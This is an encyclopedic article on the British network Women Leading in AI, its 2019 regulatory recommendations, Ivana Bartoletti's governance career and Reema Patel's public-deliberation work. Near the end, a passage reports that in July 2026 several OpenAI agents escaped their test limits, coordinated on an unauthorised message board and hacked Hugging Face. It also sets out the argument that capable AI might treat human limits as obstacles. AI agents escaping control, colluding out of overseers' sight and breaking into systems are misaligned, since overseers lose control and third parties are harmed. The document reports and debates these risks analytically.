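# Women Leading in AI: its members and the later careers of its founders

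## The network, its founders and the people around it

Women Leading in AI (WLinAI) is a British network that Ivana Bartoletti, a privacy specialist, and Allison Gardner, a university lecturer in computing, started in 2018. They wanted to bring women into decisions about how artificial intelligence (AI) is built and regulated. The network is known mainly for its 2019 report, "10 Principles of Responsible AI", in which it asked the British government for binding rules at a time when many companies were writing their own voluntary codes.

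The report's underlying question was who should hold AI to account, and the people around the network answered it differently in their later careers. Bartoletti took charge of AI governance at a large technology company. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks that an organisation or a state uses to control how it builds and uses AI. Gardner worked on technical standards and then entered Parliament. Reema Patel, who spoke at the launch of the 2019 report, has spent much of her career giving the public a say over technology. Her connection to the network is looser than Bartoletti's or Gardner's, and its exact nature needs to be described carefully.

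### Why it began

Earlier in 2018 Bartoletti had published an article in the Guardian whose headline urged women to act before male-designed robots took over their lives. She was then chair of the Fabian Women's Network, part of the Fabian Society, a left-wing organisation affiliated to the Labour Party. She was concerned about algorithmic bias, in which an automated system produces systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others.

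7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019), a repost of a Forbes article, reports that critics had accused a search engine of ethnic bias in its results for "unprofessional hairstyles" and a social network of showing certain job adverts only to men. Bartoletti also complained that the voice assistants in people's homes were female and subservient by default.

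Bias of this kind can arise without ill will, because a system that learns from data learns from what people did before. If an employer mostly hired men, the system will learn to prefer men. Gardner put more weight on who builds the systems. In the Response-ability.tech podcast interview *Dr Allison Gardiner* (the title misspells her name), she called diversity, plainly meaning the lack of it, "one of the fundamental reasons" for the errors behind algorithmic bias. Both explanations can be true, but they point to different remedies. A mixed team may notice a fault that a team of men would miss, but it can still train a system on skewed records. Recruiting more women was therefore unlikely to be enough, and someone would also have to check the systems.

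The network's first conference took place on 22 May 2018 at the London School of Economics. According to Jersey Finance's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence*, Gardner organised it and Bartoletti chaired it. RegHorizon's *Ivana Bartoletti* dates the network's launch to the same month, so the conference was probably the launch, or close to it.

Much of the day was about work. Catherine Colebrook, chief economist at the think tank IPPR, cited research suggesting that women are less likely to look for different jobs. If that also makes them less likely to retrain, automation of low-skilled work, where many women are employed, would leave them behind. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, placed AI among the labour market's existing problems, such as poor productivity and insecure jobs. Talks like these probably explain why four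 of the ten recommendations in the following year's report deal with employment and skills.

Paula Boddington, who was researching codes of ethics for AI at Oxford, spoke about how hard the underlying questions are. The Jersey Finance account presents her talk alongside the case of Enron, the American energy company that had an admirable code of ethics and ignored it. Participants also discussed whether algorithms should be checked for bias and whether the law should require AI to reflect the diversity of its users. The account ends with practical advice for companies, all of it voluntary and all of it steps that Enron could have taken: adopt principles, build them into corporate governance and educate the board. The network later addressed its own programme to the government.

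### Who founded it

Bartoletti and Gardner both have a well-documented claim to have co-founded Women Leading in AI. AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) describes Bartoletti as a co-founder, as did coverage of the 2019 report. RegHorizon calls her the founder, as does *IGF 2022 Lightning Talk 2 A Global Framework to AI Transparency* (2022), the programme entry for a talk she gave at the United Nations-backed Internet Governance Forum. *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House*, a news item from Gardner's employer, Keele University, calls her a co-founder. Finding Ada's *Dr Allison Gardner* also supports her claim and gives 2018 as the founding year.

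It is less certain whether there was a third founder. Response-ability.tech's *Allison Gardner* describes her as "one of the co-founders", which could mean two founders or more. There is no comparable evidence for anyone else.

As of 2026, Bartoletti is Global Chief Privacy and AI Governance Officer at Wipro, an Indian technology services company. In 2018 Gardner was a teaching fellow at Keele and a councillor in Newcastle-under-Lyme. She has been the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South since July 2024.

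### Reema Patel's place

The confusion may arise because Patel did help to found the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works in the same field and was set up in the same year. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, established it in 2018 as an independent British research institute on data and AI. *AI and Gender* (Collett and Dillon, 2019) calls it a "research and deliberative body". "Deliberative" refers to public deliberation, in which members of the public, usually selected to reflect the population, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Patel led that side of the institute's work.

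The Ada Lovelace Institute's biography of Patel places her in its "founding team", NatCen's *Reema Patel* says that she co-founded it, and Tech Policy Press' *Reema Patel* calls her a founder. None mentions Women Leading in AI. Short biographies leave much out, so the omission proves little by itself. It carries more weight alongside coverage of the 2019 launch, which lists Bartoletti among the speakers as the network's co-founder and Patel as a representative of the institute.

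Patel and Bartoletti had an older connection through Labour politics. Patel was secretary of the Fabian Women's Network, according to Kankhwende's *Reema Patel*, and Bartoletti was its chair in 2018. It is not clear whether they held office at the same time, but they very likely moved in the same circle. Patel was an ally who shared a platform with Women Leading in AI, but there is no good evidence that she founded it or formally belonged to it.

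### Members and speakers

Members other than the two founders are hard to identify. RegHorizon describes a "thriving international group of scientists, industry leaders and policy experts", and 7wData describes a network of leaders from technology, science, politics, business and think tanks, but neither names any of them. The Portobello Bookshop's *Ivana Bartoletti* calls Women Leading in AI a "lobby group", which is perhaps a better description, since its main product was a set of demands on government.

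The speakers are much easier to identify, and some of them became prominent. Digital Jersey's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces the conference account, names its author, the consultant Alexsis Wintour, and includes captioned photographs. One shows Tabitha Goldstaub beside Zoë Webster. Goldstaub, co-founder of the AI festival CogX, later chaired the British government's AI Council and has since co-founded a company called Lichen AI. Webster, then at Innovate UK, the state agency that funds business innovation, went on to direct AI at the telecoms company BT and now works as an independent consultant. Seema Malhotra, a Labour MP and president of the Fabian Women's Network, also spoke, as did Jade Leung, who was researching AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

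Speaking at a conference did not make someone a member of the network. Sue Daley spoke in both 2018 and 2019, but as head of the AI programme at techUK, the trade association for the companies that the network wanted to regulate. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, also came to both events. Two appearances suggest only sympathy or interest.

In 2018, Imogen Parker of the Nuffield Foundation presented the Ada Lovelace Institute, then still taking shape, in a talk that bears directly on what Patel did next. She asked the audience, among other things, how to create "more powerful public voices to shape practice". The network and the institute thus had contact from the network's first month.

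### The 2019 recommendations

RegHorizon refers to the network's "2018 report", but Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI* dates the report to 2019, which is correct. Best Practice AI, a London advisory firm, attended the launch in Parliament and wrote about it, and the 2019 Forbes article presents the recommendations as new. RegHorizon's biography mentions an award that Bartoletti won in 2019, so it was written in retrospect. Perhaps the network began drafting the report after the 2018 conference, and the two dates were confused.

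In most of its ten recommendations, the network asked for regulation. It wanted the state to control the deployment of AI much as it controls medicines, with a regulator working alongside the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. This regulator would audit algorithms, investigate complaints from individuals and issue fines. Before using a system that significantly affects people, an organisation would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented check of whom the system may affect and how. Companies could obtain a "Certificate of Fairness" to display as a kite mark, the British term for a symbol of tested quality, and holders would face reduced legal liability. Public bodies using AI for certain purposes would have to tell citizens that a machine had made a decision, explain how,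 and say what would need to change for the result to be different. Employers would have to publish the effect of AI on their workforce, offer retraining to staff whose jobs they automated, and pay into a digital skills fund for those they could not redeploy. The list ends with a skills audit and a training programme, and only the tenth recommendation explicitly mentions women.

The most ambitious of these ideas is to regulate algorithms like medicines, so that they are checked before they can do harm. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a product, so the maker has to prove its case. But when an algorithm wrongly turns someone down for a loan, the system is already in use, and the applicant has to suspect a fault and complain.

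The certificate fits poorly with this because companies would help write the test and then benefit from passing it. Its criteria were "to be defined at industry level", as with food labelling, and a company that held one would face less legal risk in court. That might be a fair bargain and a real incentive if the criteria were strict, but lax criteria could leave a person who had suffered discrimination worse off than without the certificate. Much would have depended on whether the new regulator could overrule the industry's criteria, which the recommendation does not specify.

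Women Leading in AI's report stands out among its contemporaries because it was written for lawmakers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, lists it with documents from Intel, Telefónica, Microsoft and a European Union expert group. The survey notes that the Finnish company Tieto wrote its guidelines for itself and that Microsoft wrote its advice on chatbots for developers.

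Some of those people were at the launch. Jo Stevens, a Labour MP on the select committee that covered digital policy, said that the big technology companies had run out of time to regulate themselves. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued that regulation could create commercial opportunities and need not stifle them. Daley was more cautious and asked whether an existing institution could house the regulator, to avoid duplication. Roger Taylor, of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, raised a harder problem, which was that the power to decide what counts as fair is not spread equally among the people who live with the results. A regulator with a strong mandate would not solve this, since somebody would still have to choose the standard of fairness it enforced. Patel's interest in public deliberation is relevant here, but the ten recommendations include no role for the public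 in setting the rules, only a right for citizens to receive an explanation and to complain.

### Whether it is still active

In 2022 the network appeared at the Internet Governance Forum with Equality Now, a women's rights organisation, and Bartoletti called for an international framework for AI. She proposed a global kitemark, a larger-scale version of the 2019 British certificate, to show that a system had passed an audit for fairness. She also wanted to rebalance the burden of proof to make it easier for people to show that an algorithm had discriminated against them, which the earlier list had not included. Gardner still held the title of director in March 2023.

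After that, there are few signs of activity. AI Magazine credited Bartoletti in 2026 with co-founding the network, but that refers to 2018 and is little evidence of what the network does now. Both founders now have demanding jobs elsewhere. The network may well survive as a circle of contacts, but there is no firm evidence that it is still campaigning in 2026.

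## Ivana Bartoletti: privacy, AI governance and "An Artificial Revolution"

In May 2020, a year after Women Leading in AI made its recommendations, Bartoletti explained the politics behind them in *An Artificial Revolution*, a 144-page book that requires no technical knowledge. That month, she told Response-ability.tech that she wanted people to discuss it "at the kitchen table". She has since become a senior executive at a company that sells AI, so the book also provides a standard for judging her later work.

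### The argument of the book

Bartoletti begins by arguing that every dataset reflects choices about what to record, about whom and for what purpose, made before any software uses it. She calls the opposite belief the myth of "data neutrality". She also dislikes the common comparison of data with oil, because she thinks data behaves like capital. A company with a large store of data can build a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. She calls data collection an act of violence, a description that not every sympathetic reader found convincing.

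Systems that learn from such data reproduce old inequalities. Bartoletti considers "bias" too mild a word for this because it suggests a fault with a technical fix. She agrees with the legal scholar Sandra Wachter that nobody can automate fairness. People have to decide what a fair outcome would be and then make the system produce it.

Bartoletti also argues that automation hides human work. In her example, low-paid workers train algorithms to recognise cancerous polyps, but the patient sees only the machine. This part of her argument has held up well. Research published by the Social Science Research Council describes an unstable and underpaid workforce behind systems that customers take for AI, and some companies have hired people to impersonate chatbots.

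She then argues that the owners of these systems have power because they can use what they know about people to influence them, and she wants privacy to include "freedom from persuasion". Populists benefit because advertising systems that outsiders cannot easily inspect let them send a message to exactly the people likely to respond. Her publisher advertises a "symbiotic relationship" between AI and right-wing populism, but Bartoletti is more careful. She thinks social media has been "perhaps the most effective tool of populists", though she does not blame it for the rise of populism.

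Her remedy is political. When the British government encouraged patients to put health questions to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to relieve family doctors, Bartoletti thought the health service needed more money and that no voice assistant could replace it. She asks why AI has provoked no popular movement like the one against nuclear weapons, and calls for oversight and international law. Her detailed proposals were fairly moderate. She told Response-ability.tech that privacy, human rights and discrimination law already applied to AI, and that governments should first run a "fitness test" to find the gaps. She was also angry at the idea that more women in coding would solve the problem. She wanted more women leading companies and countries and deciding what the technology was for.

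Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, praised Bartoletti's *An Artificial Revolution* (2020) as "an angry book". Reader reviews on Goodreads were more mixed. Several reviewers found the book repetitive, and one complained that Bartoletti gave no evidence for some of her claims. Another argued that populism grows out of a feeling of being left behind, which AI only makes worse. The same reviewer doubted the book's nuclear comparison because a loss of privacy is much harder to picture than a mushroom cloud.

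The complaint about evidence damages the chapter on populism most. Showing that targeted advertising won votes would require separating its effect from that of stagnant incomes, which Bartoletti herself mentions. Her claims about discrimination and hidden labour do not need this kind of proof, because investigators can document individual cases.

### From Deloitte to Wipro

Bartoletti came to technology through human rights law. She had advised a human rights minister and managed information governance for the National Health Service's counter-fraud body. In late 2020 she was a technical director at the consulting firm Deloitte. *Preliminary draft Council of Europe study on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2022), which she wrote with Xenidis, lists her as global chief privacy officer of Wipro. CIOTechOutlook's *India's Role Key in Shaping AI Rules Says Ivana Bartoletti* (2023) gives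 her the same title in November 2023. By December 2024, when Samaan interviewed her for *AI literacy is 'crucial' for individuals and more regulation is needed* (2024), her title also included AI governance.

She explained the move in AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026), saying that people can write about these issues and advise governments, but companies make the real decisions about AI: "I wanted to be in that room." Her job covers Wipro's internal systems and its work for clients. She also represents the company in regulatory consultations and looks out for risks that no law yet covers.

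### One system from proposal to monitoring

Suppose a bank asks Wipro for an AI agent to handle loan applications. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that an agent can plan and carry out a multi-step task with little human involvement. The bank's agent would collect an applicant's documents, check the credit record and recommend a decision.

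Bartoletti would start with an inventory. She told AI Magazine that most organisations do not know which AI systems they are running, who owns them, what decisions they influence or what data they use. Her first rule is "Know what you have", which she calls the boring answer. She would also ask whether the bank needed all the data it proposed to collect, a question she puts to companies in the magazine's *Wipro's Ivana Bartoletti on AI Governance and Privacy*.

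The description of the formal risk review that follows is based on general practice rather than Bartoletti's own account. The project team completes an impact assessment, reviewers grade the risk, and a senior committee examines anything graded high-risk. Wipro sells automated privacy impact assessments to clients, so it probably uses a similar process internally. The reviewers would also need to check banking law. Bartoletti told Dixit, for *AI and trust* (2025), that existing laws apply to AI, including the rules for financial services.

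She says engineers could test the agent on synthetic data, artificial records that copy the statistical patterns of real ones without describing any real applicant. She acknowledges that poor synthetic data may be inaccurate or may still allow someone to identify the people behind the original records. In Delhi in 2026, she said she also asks product managers to make agents seek a person's approval before opening very personal information.

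When the bank starts using the agent, applicants should know that they are dealing with a machine, how to challenge its output and, if they are rejected, why. The bank's staff also need protection. Bartoletti warns that employees who trust an agent as they would a knowledgeable colleague may stop using their own judgement, so she opposes systems that simulate emotions.

Monitoring after launch is again mostly general practice. The bank would keep logs, compare approval rates between groups of applicants, repeat the tests whenever the model changed, and be able to switch the agent off. Wipro's brochure lists a privacy audit at this stage.

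Bartoletti proposes a principle of "non-delegable responsibility", which would settle who is responsible if the agent wrongly rejected a thousand people. She told AI Magazine that an organisation deploying an agent cannot pass the blame to the agent, to another company in the supply chain or to the user who started it. The rule would help the rejected applicants, who would know whom to pursue. It would also suit suppliers, because on a strict reading the bank, not Wipro, would be responsible.

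### The Council of Europe study

Her most substantial research was for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union. She and Raphaële Xenidis, a scholar of European law at Sciences Po in Paris, wrote *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2023), whose full title also refers to equality and the risk of discrimination. The study is dated August 2023, and the Council announced it that October in *Tackling bias in artificial intelligence systems to promote equality* (2023).

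Their main finding is that bias can enter at every stage of a system's life, not only through the data. Designers may choose a harmless-looking measure that acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race. Testers may use a benchmark that leaves out some of the people the system will serve. A company may also use a model for a task it wasn't built for.

The two authors support this with cases such as Amazon's program for ranking job candidates. Amazon trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked women down. Neutralising words such as "women" did not fix this, because the program could infer a candidate's sex from other details, and Amazon abandoned it. This is good evidence for Bartoletti's older claim that technical repairs fall short, although it is only one case and a better repair might have worked.

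In another case, the research group AlgorithmWatch placed job adverts on Facebook without choosing an audience. Facebook's system still showed an advert for a truck driver to 4,864 men and 386 women, and one for an educator to 6,456 women and 258 men. Women who weren't shown the truck driver advert would not have known to complain about it.

Bartoletti and Xenidis also found reasons to distrust human supervision. People tend to approve what a machine recommends, and in one experiment participants treated white defendants more leniently than others with similar risk scores. Bartoletti's safeguard of having a person approve an agent's request is therefore weaker than it looks, unless that person has the time and confidence to refuse.

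Their recommendations go further than the 2019 list. They wanted mandatory assessments of discrimination risk throughout a system's life, public supervision and ways for victims to sue together. They also asked governments to consider requiring organisations that use AI to publish statistics, so that outsiders could look for discriminatory effects. They called for a dedicated recommendation on AI and equality from the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body.

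The ministers adopted that recommendation, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), on 4 March 2026. They asked governments to require impact assessments before and after deployment, but on audits they would only "strongly encourage" companies. Equality bodies would gain the right to test AI systems only if governments considered the idea and agreed. Unlike a treaty, the recommendation is not binding. Bartoletti can reasonably claim some credit for it, though an expert committee worked on the text and many organisations commented on drafts.

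### The Alliance for Universal Digital Rights

One of those organisations was the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), which Women Leading in AI and Equality Now formed in 2022. AUDRi wants governments to agree on a binding framework of digital rights and has drafted nine principles for it. Their topics include internet access, privacy, free expression, minority languages and protection from online abuse. AUDRi's members object to relying on voluntary codes, which they say private companies drive without proper government oversight.

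The boldest proposal on AI is a "presumption of algorithmic bias", which would require a company to show that its system was fair. This would make concrete Bartoletti's 2022 call to rebalance the burden of proof. It would give companies a strong reason to test their products and keep records, but it might also penalise small firms with fair systems that could not afford to prove it. AUDRi asks only that governments consider the idea.

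So far, AUDRi has mainly succeeded in organising people and joining the discussion. It worked with APC (a network of internet rights groups) and several other organisations to draft ten feminist principles for the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation. AUDRi's *2025 Wrapped* (2025) reports a new African group with members from five countries, and submissions to several UN bodies and the Council of Europe. It also reports that negotiators removed commitments on gender from the draft outcome of a UN review of the information society, and that AUDRi signed an open letter in protest.

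The binding framework is still only a demand. In December 2025, AUDRi's report still associated Bartoletti with Women Leading in AI, which makes it one of the few recent traces of the network.

### Can a company's own officer hold it to account?

An officer inside a company has advantages over an outside critic because she can see a system before anyone uses it, question the engineers and have the design changed while that is still easy. The woman who never saw the truck driver advert could do none of this. Bartoletti is right that somebody has to do the job, and since she has written an angry book about data, she is probably a better choice than most.

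But her employer, Wipro, makes money when clients adopt more AI. It opened a centre for Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026, according to Odisha Diary's *Wipro Advances Enterprise AI Leadership with an Applied AI Center of Excellence* (2026). Two months later it announced plans for 10,000 specialists to work on Google's AI products, as Rediff's *Wipro To Train 10,000 AI Specialists With Google Cloud* (2026) reports. Bartoletti presents good governance as a competitive advantage. It often will be, since a lender that discriminates may lose customers and lawsuits. But the commercial argument gives a company no reason to abandon a harmful system that is profitable and unlikely to attract attention.

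Her public positions have also shifted in emphasis. In March 2026 she called India's preference for soft guidelines practical, as Aryan reports in *Technolegal approach of India on AI pragmatic*. That view is hard to reconcile with AUDRi's complaint about voluntary codes, or with her book, in which she wanted the law to step in. Her employer, Wipro, is an Indian company, so she faces a question that an outside critic would not, which is whether her job changed her mind. The shift does not show that it did, and she may simply think that different countries need different rules.

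The study with Xenidis is evidence in her favour. Bartoletti was already at Wipro when she co-wrote it, the title page gives her post, and several of the recommendations would impose costs on companies like her employer. Such disclosure does not always satisfy people. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, objected in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, to a man chairing a public research agency while lobbying for Anthropic. She asked whether some conflicts of interest are too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. Bartoletti's case is milder, because she advises the Council of Europe and does not control public money.

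In her 2020 book, Bartoletti credited fearless advocates and workers, including the Google employees who walked out, with exposing the industry's faults, and she complained that big companies set the terms of the debate. She still held this view in 2024, when she told Samaan that finding where AI goes wrong included auditing and investigative journalism, and that responsibility lay with the companies that make the products and the governments that regulate them. By the standard of her book, a company's own officer cannot replace outside scrutiny, because the company pays the officer and can dismiss them, though a good officer can make that scrutiny easier by keeping honest records and opening systems to testing.

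### The apocalypse article after July 2026

On 3 May 2023 the Guardian published an article by Bartoletti headlined "Another warning about the AI apocalypse? I don't buy it". She had given one reason for her scepticism in the book, where she complained that people worried about the advanced robots of the future and neglected "the more urgent question of what AI is doing now". Her later work suggests a second reason, which is that blaming the machine can let the people who built it and profit from it avoid responsibility.

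Many others share this position. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch criticises industry leaders for treating superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as inevitable. It is also wary of longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues more mildly that extreme risks are possible, but that researchers should deal with urgent harms first because their resources are limited.

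People who fear extinction from AI expect that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would, even without malice, treat the limits people set as obstacles, and that people might be unable to stop it once it could act faster than they could respond. Society usually learns to control a technology from its accidents, but it could not learn from extinction, so safety work would have to come beforehand, even if the probability were low. They can add that the choice between addressing present and future harms is partly false, because independent testing and compulsory incident reports would help with both.

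The events of July 2026 gave them better evidence than they had in 2023. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits the company had set for a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Onwurah described the incident in her September letter and asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

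The attack weakens the case for treating loss of control as a problem for later, because AI agents have already cooperated to get round their limits and then broken into another company's systems. Bartoletti should therefore take the problem seriously by her own test of urgency. Nobody died, however, and the attack does not prove that AI will destroy humanity. In August, Il Foglio's *Waiting for the AI Tartars* (2026) was still ridiculing the summer's prophecies of doom.

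To some extent she already did. Two months before the attack, she told AI Magazine that agents act "often faster than any human can track", which made it difficult to say who was responsible. She had also warned in 2020 that uncontrolled AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. She does not appear to have withdrawn the 2023 article or commented publicly on the attack.

Her principle of non-delegable responsibility would help after an incident like this, but it has two gaps. She framed it for organisations that deploy an agent, and OpenAI was still testing these ones. She also limited it to "foreseeable consequences", and a company could argue that it had not foreseen the escape, though that will be harder to argue after July. Even without these gaps, the principle mainly settles who is responsible for harm that has already happened, so it offers little to people who fear extinction,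 which would leave nobody to hold responsible.

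## Reema Patel: giving the public a say over data and AI

Reema Patel, who spoke at the launch of the 2019 recommendations, thinks people rejected by an algorithm should help write the rules that govern such decisions. Under the rules Bartoletti proposes, they could demand an explanation and pursue the company responsible, but would have no part in writing the rules.

The case for giving the public a say is partly that technical expertise can't settle questions of values. Engineers can measure how often a facial recognition system picks out the wrong person, but they have no special authority on how many mistakes are worth making to catch a burglar. The people who will live with the answer have at least as good a claim to decide. They also know things that designers may not, such as what it is like when the police keep stopping you for no reason. A poll alone would be a poor way to ask them,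 because most people would answer before they had thought about the subject, and their guesses would be counted with considered opinions. Once people have heard evidence, questioned experts and argued with each other, they can explain what they would accept and on what conditions.

### The Citizens' Economic Council

Before she turned to AI, Patel worked on giving the public a say over economic policy. At the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a London charity, she managed the Citizens' Economic Council, a two-year programme. The RSA's *Building a public culture of Economics* puts the council's membership at 59. One group in London and another in Manchester each met four times, then came together for a final summit in Birmingham. The RSA also ran outreach sessions in deprived areas.

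In the full report of the same name, Patel, Gibbon and Greenham (2018) recommended that the Bank of England set up regional panels of citizens. In *Climbing the Public Engagement Ladder* (2018), a speech at the report's launch, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, promised to adopt the idea in full. A conversation with charities in Nottingham in 2016 had shown him why it might help. They told him they had seen no economic recovery, and when he plotted output by region, he found that only London and the South-East had passed their peak from before the financial crisis. This supports the claim that ordinary people know things experts miss, although Haldane learned it from an open conversation rather than a deliberative panel.

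Response-ability.tech credits the council with influencing the Bank's public engagement strategy. This seems fair, but the influence was limited. The Bank was already simplifying its publications and sending Haldane around the country. He promised only to listen to the new panels, and nobody proposed letting them set interest rates.

### How the Citizens' Biometrics Council worked

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Patel led the work on deliberation, held a Citizens' Biometrics Council on technologies that identify people from their faces, fingerprints, voices or other bodily features. A specialist firm, Hopkins Van Mil, recruited the participants and ran the discussions. Aidan Peppin wrote the report, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021), with contributions from Patel and Imogen Parker.

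To find members for the deliberation, a recruitment agency looked in Bristol and Manchester for people who differed in age, ethnicity, disability, work, social background and attitude to the use of data. The institute chose the two cities partly to avoid a London bias, and it paid members for their time. It wanted 60 people, but the pandemic forced some to withdraw, and 50 took part in most of the workshops.

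The institute's researchers then gave members news reports, academic studies and companies' own material as evidence, with summaries where the originals were too difficult. Members also questioned speakers from the Metropolitan Police, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, technology companies and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). An outside oversight group advised on whether the evidence was balanced.

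Most of the work took place in small groups, where a facilitator helped everyone to speak. The council was to meet for three weekends in each city, but lockdown stopped it in March 2020, after two weekends in Bristol and one in Manchester. It resumed online in the autumn, in sessions of up to two hours. Peppin gives 60 hours of workshops, probably for both cities together, since the original timetable allowed about 36 hours for each. Separate groups of ethnic minority, disabled and LGBTQI+ people met before and after the main workshops to suggest topics and comment on the findings.

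Finally, members wrote recommendations on what uses of biometrics are "OK" and what uses are not. They did not have to agree, and the institute published their statements almost unedited, so some of them conflict. One group asked for 99% accuracy in police systems and 95% elsewhere, while another insisted on 100%, which no system can guarantee.

The members agreed more on the main points. They wanted a new law covering companies as well as the police, a single independent body with the power to punish, and minimum standards that a system must meet before anyone uses it in public. Companies would have to ask people to opt in, but members accepted that this could not apply to policing, because criminals would opt out. They did not favour a sweeping ban, although one recommendation opposed large-scale use until laws were in place.

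One group also wanted a "Biometrics Officer" in every company. The role resembles Bartoletti's job at Wipro, except that the officer would have to deal with an outside ethics committee drawn from across society. A conscientious officer could take concerns to that committee if the company did not want to listen.

### What the facial recognition survey adds

A year before the council, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the polling company YouGov to survey 4,109 people aged 16 and over about facial recognition. The institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) names no authors, but CSaP, a Cambridge policy network, lists Patel as a co-author.

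Given appropriate safeguards, 70% would let the police use the technology in criminal investigations, though a second chart in the report puts the figure at 63%. Only 49% would allow it in everyday policing, 7% in supermarkets to track shoppers, and 4% in recruitment to judge candidates' mood and personality. A majority (55%) wanted the government to restrict police use to specific circumstances, but 65% opposed a complete ban on it. While 46% agreed that people should be able to consent or opt out, 28% disagreed.

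The survey also provides the best argument for deliberation. Although 90% of respondents had heard of facial recognition, only 53% claimed to know anything about it. Of those comfortable with police use, 18% gave the technology's accuracy as a reason, even though more than 90% of matches in British police trials had reportedly been wrong. Some of the support therefore depended on a mistake that a short session with an expert could have corrected.

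A survey can show how common an opinion is, which a council of 50 cannot. But this survey had only 236 respondents from ethnic minorities, a weakness because facial recognition tends to be less accurate for them. Of these, 61% were comfortable with police use, compared with 67% of all respondents, and with so few people, chance could just about explain the gap. A council can show why people hold their opinions and what would change them. One young Black member, for example, feared that the technology would carry over the stigma behind needless police stops.

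Both the respondents and the council members broadly accepted some police use within legal limits, and the council worked out what those limits should be. Peppin does not count members' opinions before and after deliberation, or compare them with those of people who had not deliberated, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence changed anyone's mind. This leaves a gap in the case for deliberation as a better guide than a poll.

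Patel's argument is stronger about how others use the results. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute announced that most people in a survey wanted restrictions on facial recognition. In *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, the Home Office cites the same survey as evidence of around 70% support for police use in investigations, without mentioning that the question assumed safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader could draw opposite conclusions from them. The council's conclusions would be harder to cite without the safeguards, because its members mostly wrote down conditions.

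### Five levels of participation

Patel was the lead author of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), to which five colleagues contributed. Allison Gardner reviewed a draft. Patel and her colleagues studied more than 100 cases and arranged the methods by how much power they give the public, adapting Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation.

At the lowest level, "inform", an organisation tells people what it is doing. Amsterdam and Helsinki publish registers of the algorithms in their public services, but this gives residents no say over the algorithms. To "consult" is to ask for opinions. About 1,000 people attended workshops for CityVerve, a project in Manchester that used sensors to collect data on health, transport and the environment, but the organisers did not have to follow their advice.

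To "involve" people means giving them the time and evidence to advise properly, as the Citizens' Biometrics Council did. To "collaborate" with them means letting them negotiate the terms. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, planned a mental health databank that young people in India, South Africa and Britain were to help design and test. To "empower" people means leaving the decision to them. Members of Salus Coop, a cooperative in Barcelona, set the licence for research on their health data. The licence excludes commercial projects, makes the results free to all, and lets members withdraw their data at any time.

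Giving people more power is not always better, because a cooperative requires a lot of its members, and people without time or money may stay away. Patel and her colleagues also found no successful pilot that had built deliberation into the running of a data-sharing partnership, so their evidence is weakest for the methods that would change the most. Colleagues have since continued the work, and Patel contributed only the foreword to a follow-up, Field Reid and Modhvadia's *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship* (2024).

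### From Ipsos to Public Voices in AI

After the institute, Patel headed deliberative engagement at the research company Ipsos. According to People Powered, her work there included directing the Global Science Partnership, which engaged the public in several countries for Britain's presidency of COP26, the 2021 United Nations climate conference. She also developed a toolkit for inclusive policymaking. She now runs her own research firm, Elgon Social. According to Tech Policy Press, she also directs the Global Citizens' Assembly, which appears to be the climate assembly that People Powered describes as led by the Iswe Foundation.

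Patel's main recent work on AI was Public Voices in AI, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The Digital Good Network, a research group at the University of Sheffield, coordinated the project, and she was the network's lead on policy and public engagement. People Powered's *Resources for further reading* credits her with the project's framework and workbook, which organisations can use to assess how they include the public.

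The project team surveyed 3,513 members of the public and 4,260 experts, and paid for research led by community organisations. It also had an advisory panel of six people who all had experience of public engagement on AI. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, the panel helped choose which uses of AI the survey covered, pointed out communities that the research had missed, and commented on government officials' early designs for a new digital centre. In an article about their work, the panel members reported that less than 25% of the population felt that decisions about AI represented their views and values.

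Two other members of the team, Susan Oman and Sara Cannizzaro, found problems in Patel's field when they examined 320 pieces of research on what people think of AI. In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, Oman reports that researchers who like AI tend to find that the public likes it too, while critics tend to find public concern. She also describes "inclusion washing", in which researchers recruit a marginalised group mainly to suggest that it approves. One study concluded that black women supported AI in breast cancer diagnosis, but it had questioned only black women and worded the questions in a way that favoured that conclusion.

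### Who chooses the people and the questions

Oman and Cannizzaro's finding applies to councils as much as to surveys. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, before it convened the biometrics council. It then chose the question, selected the evidence and sorted the recommendations into themes. It also softened one recommendation. Several members wanted a new independent body, but Peppin suggested that it would be more practical to give an existing commissioner more power. He may be right, but this was the institute's view rather than that of those members.

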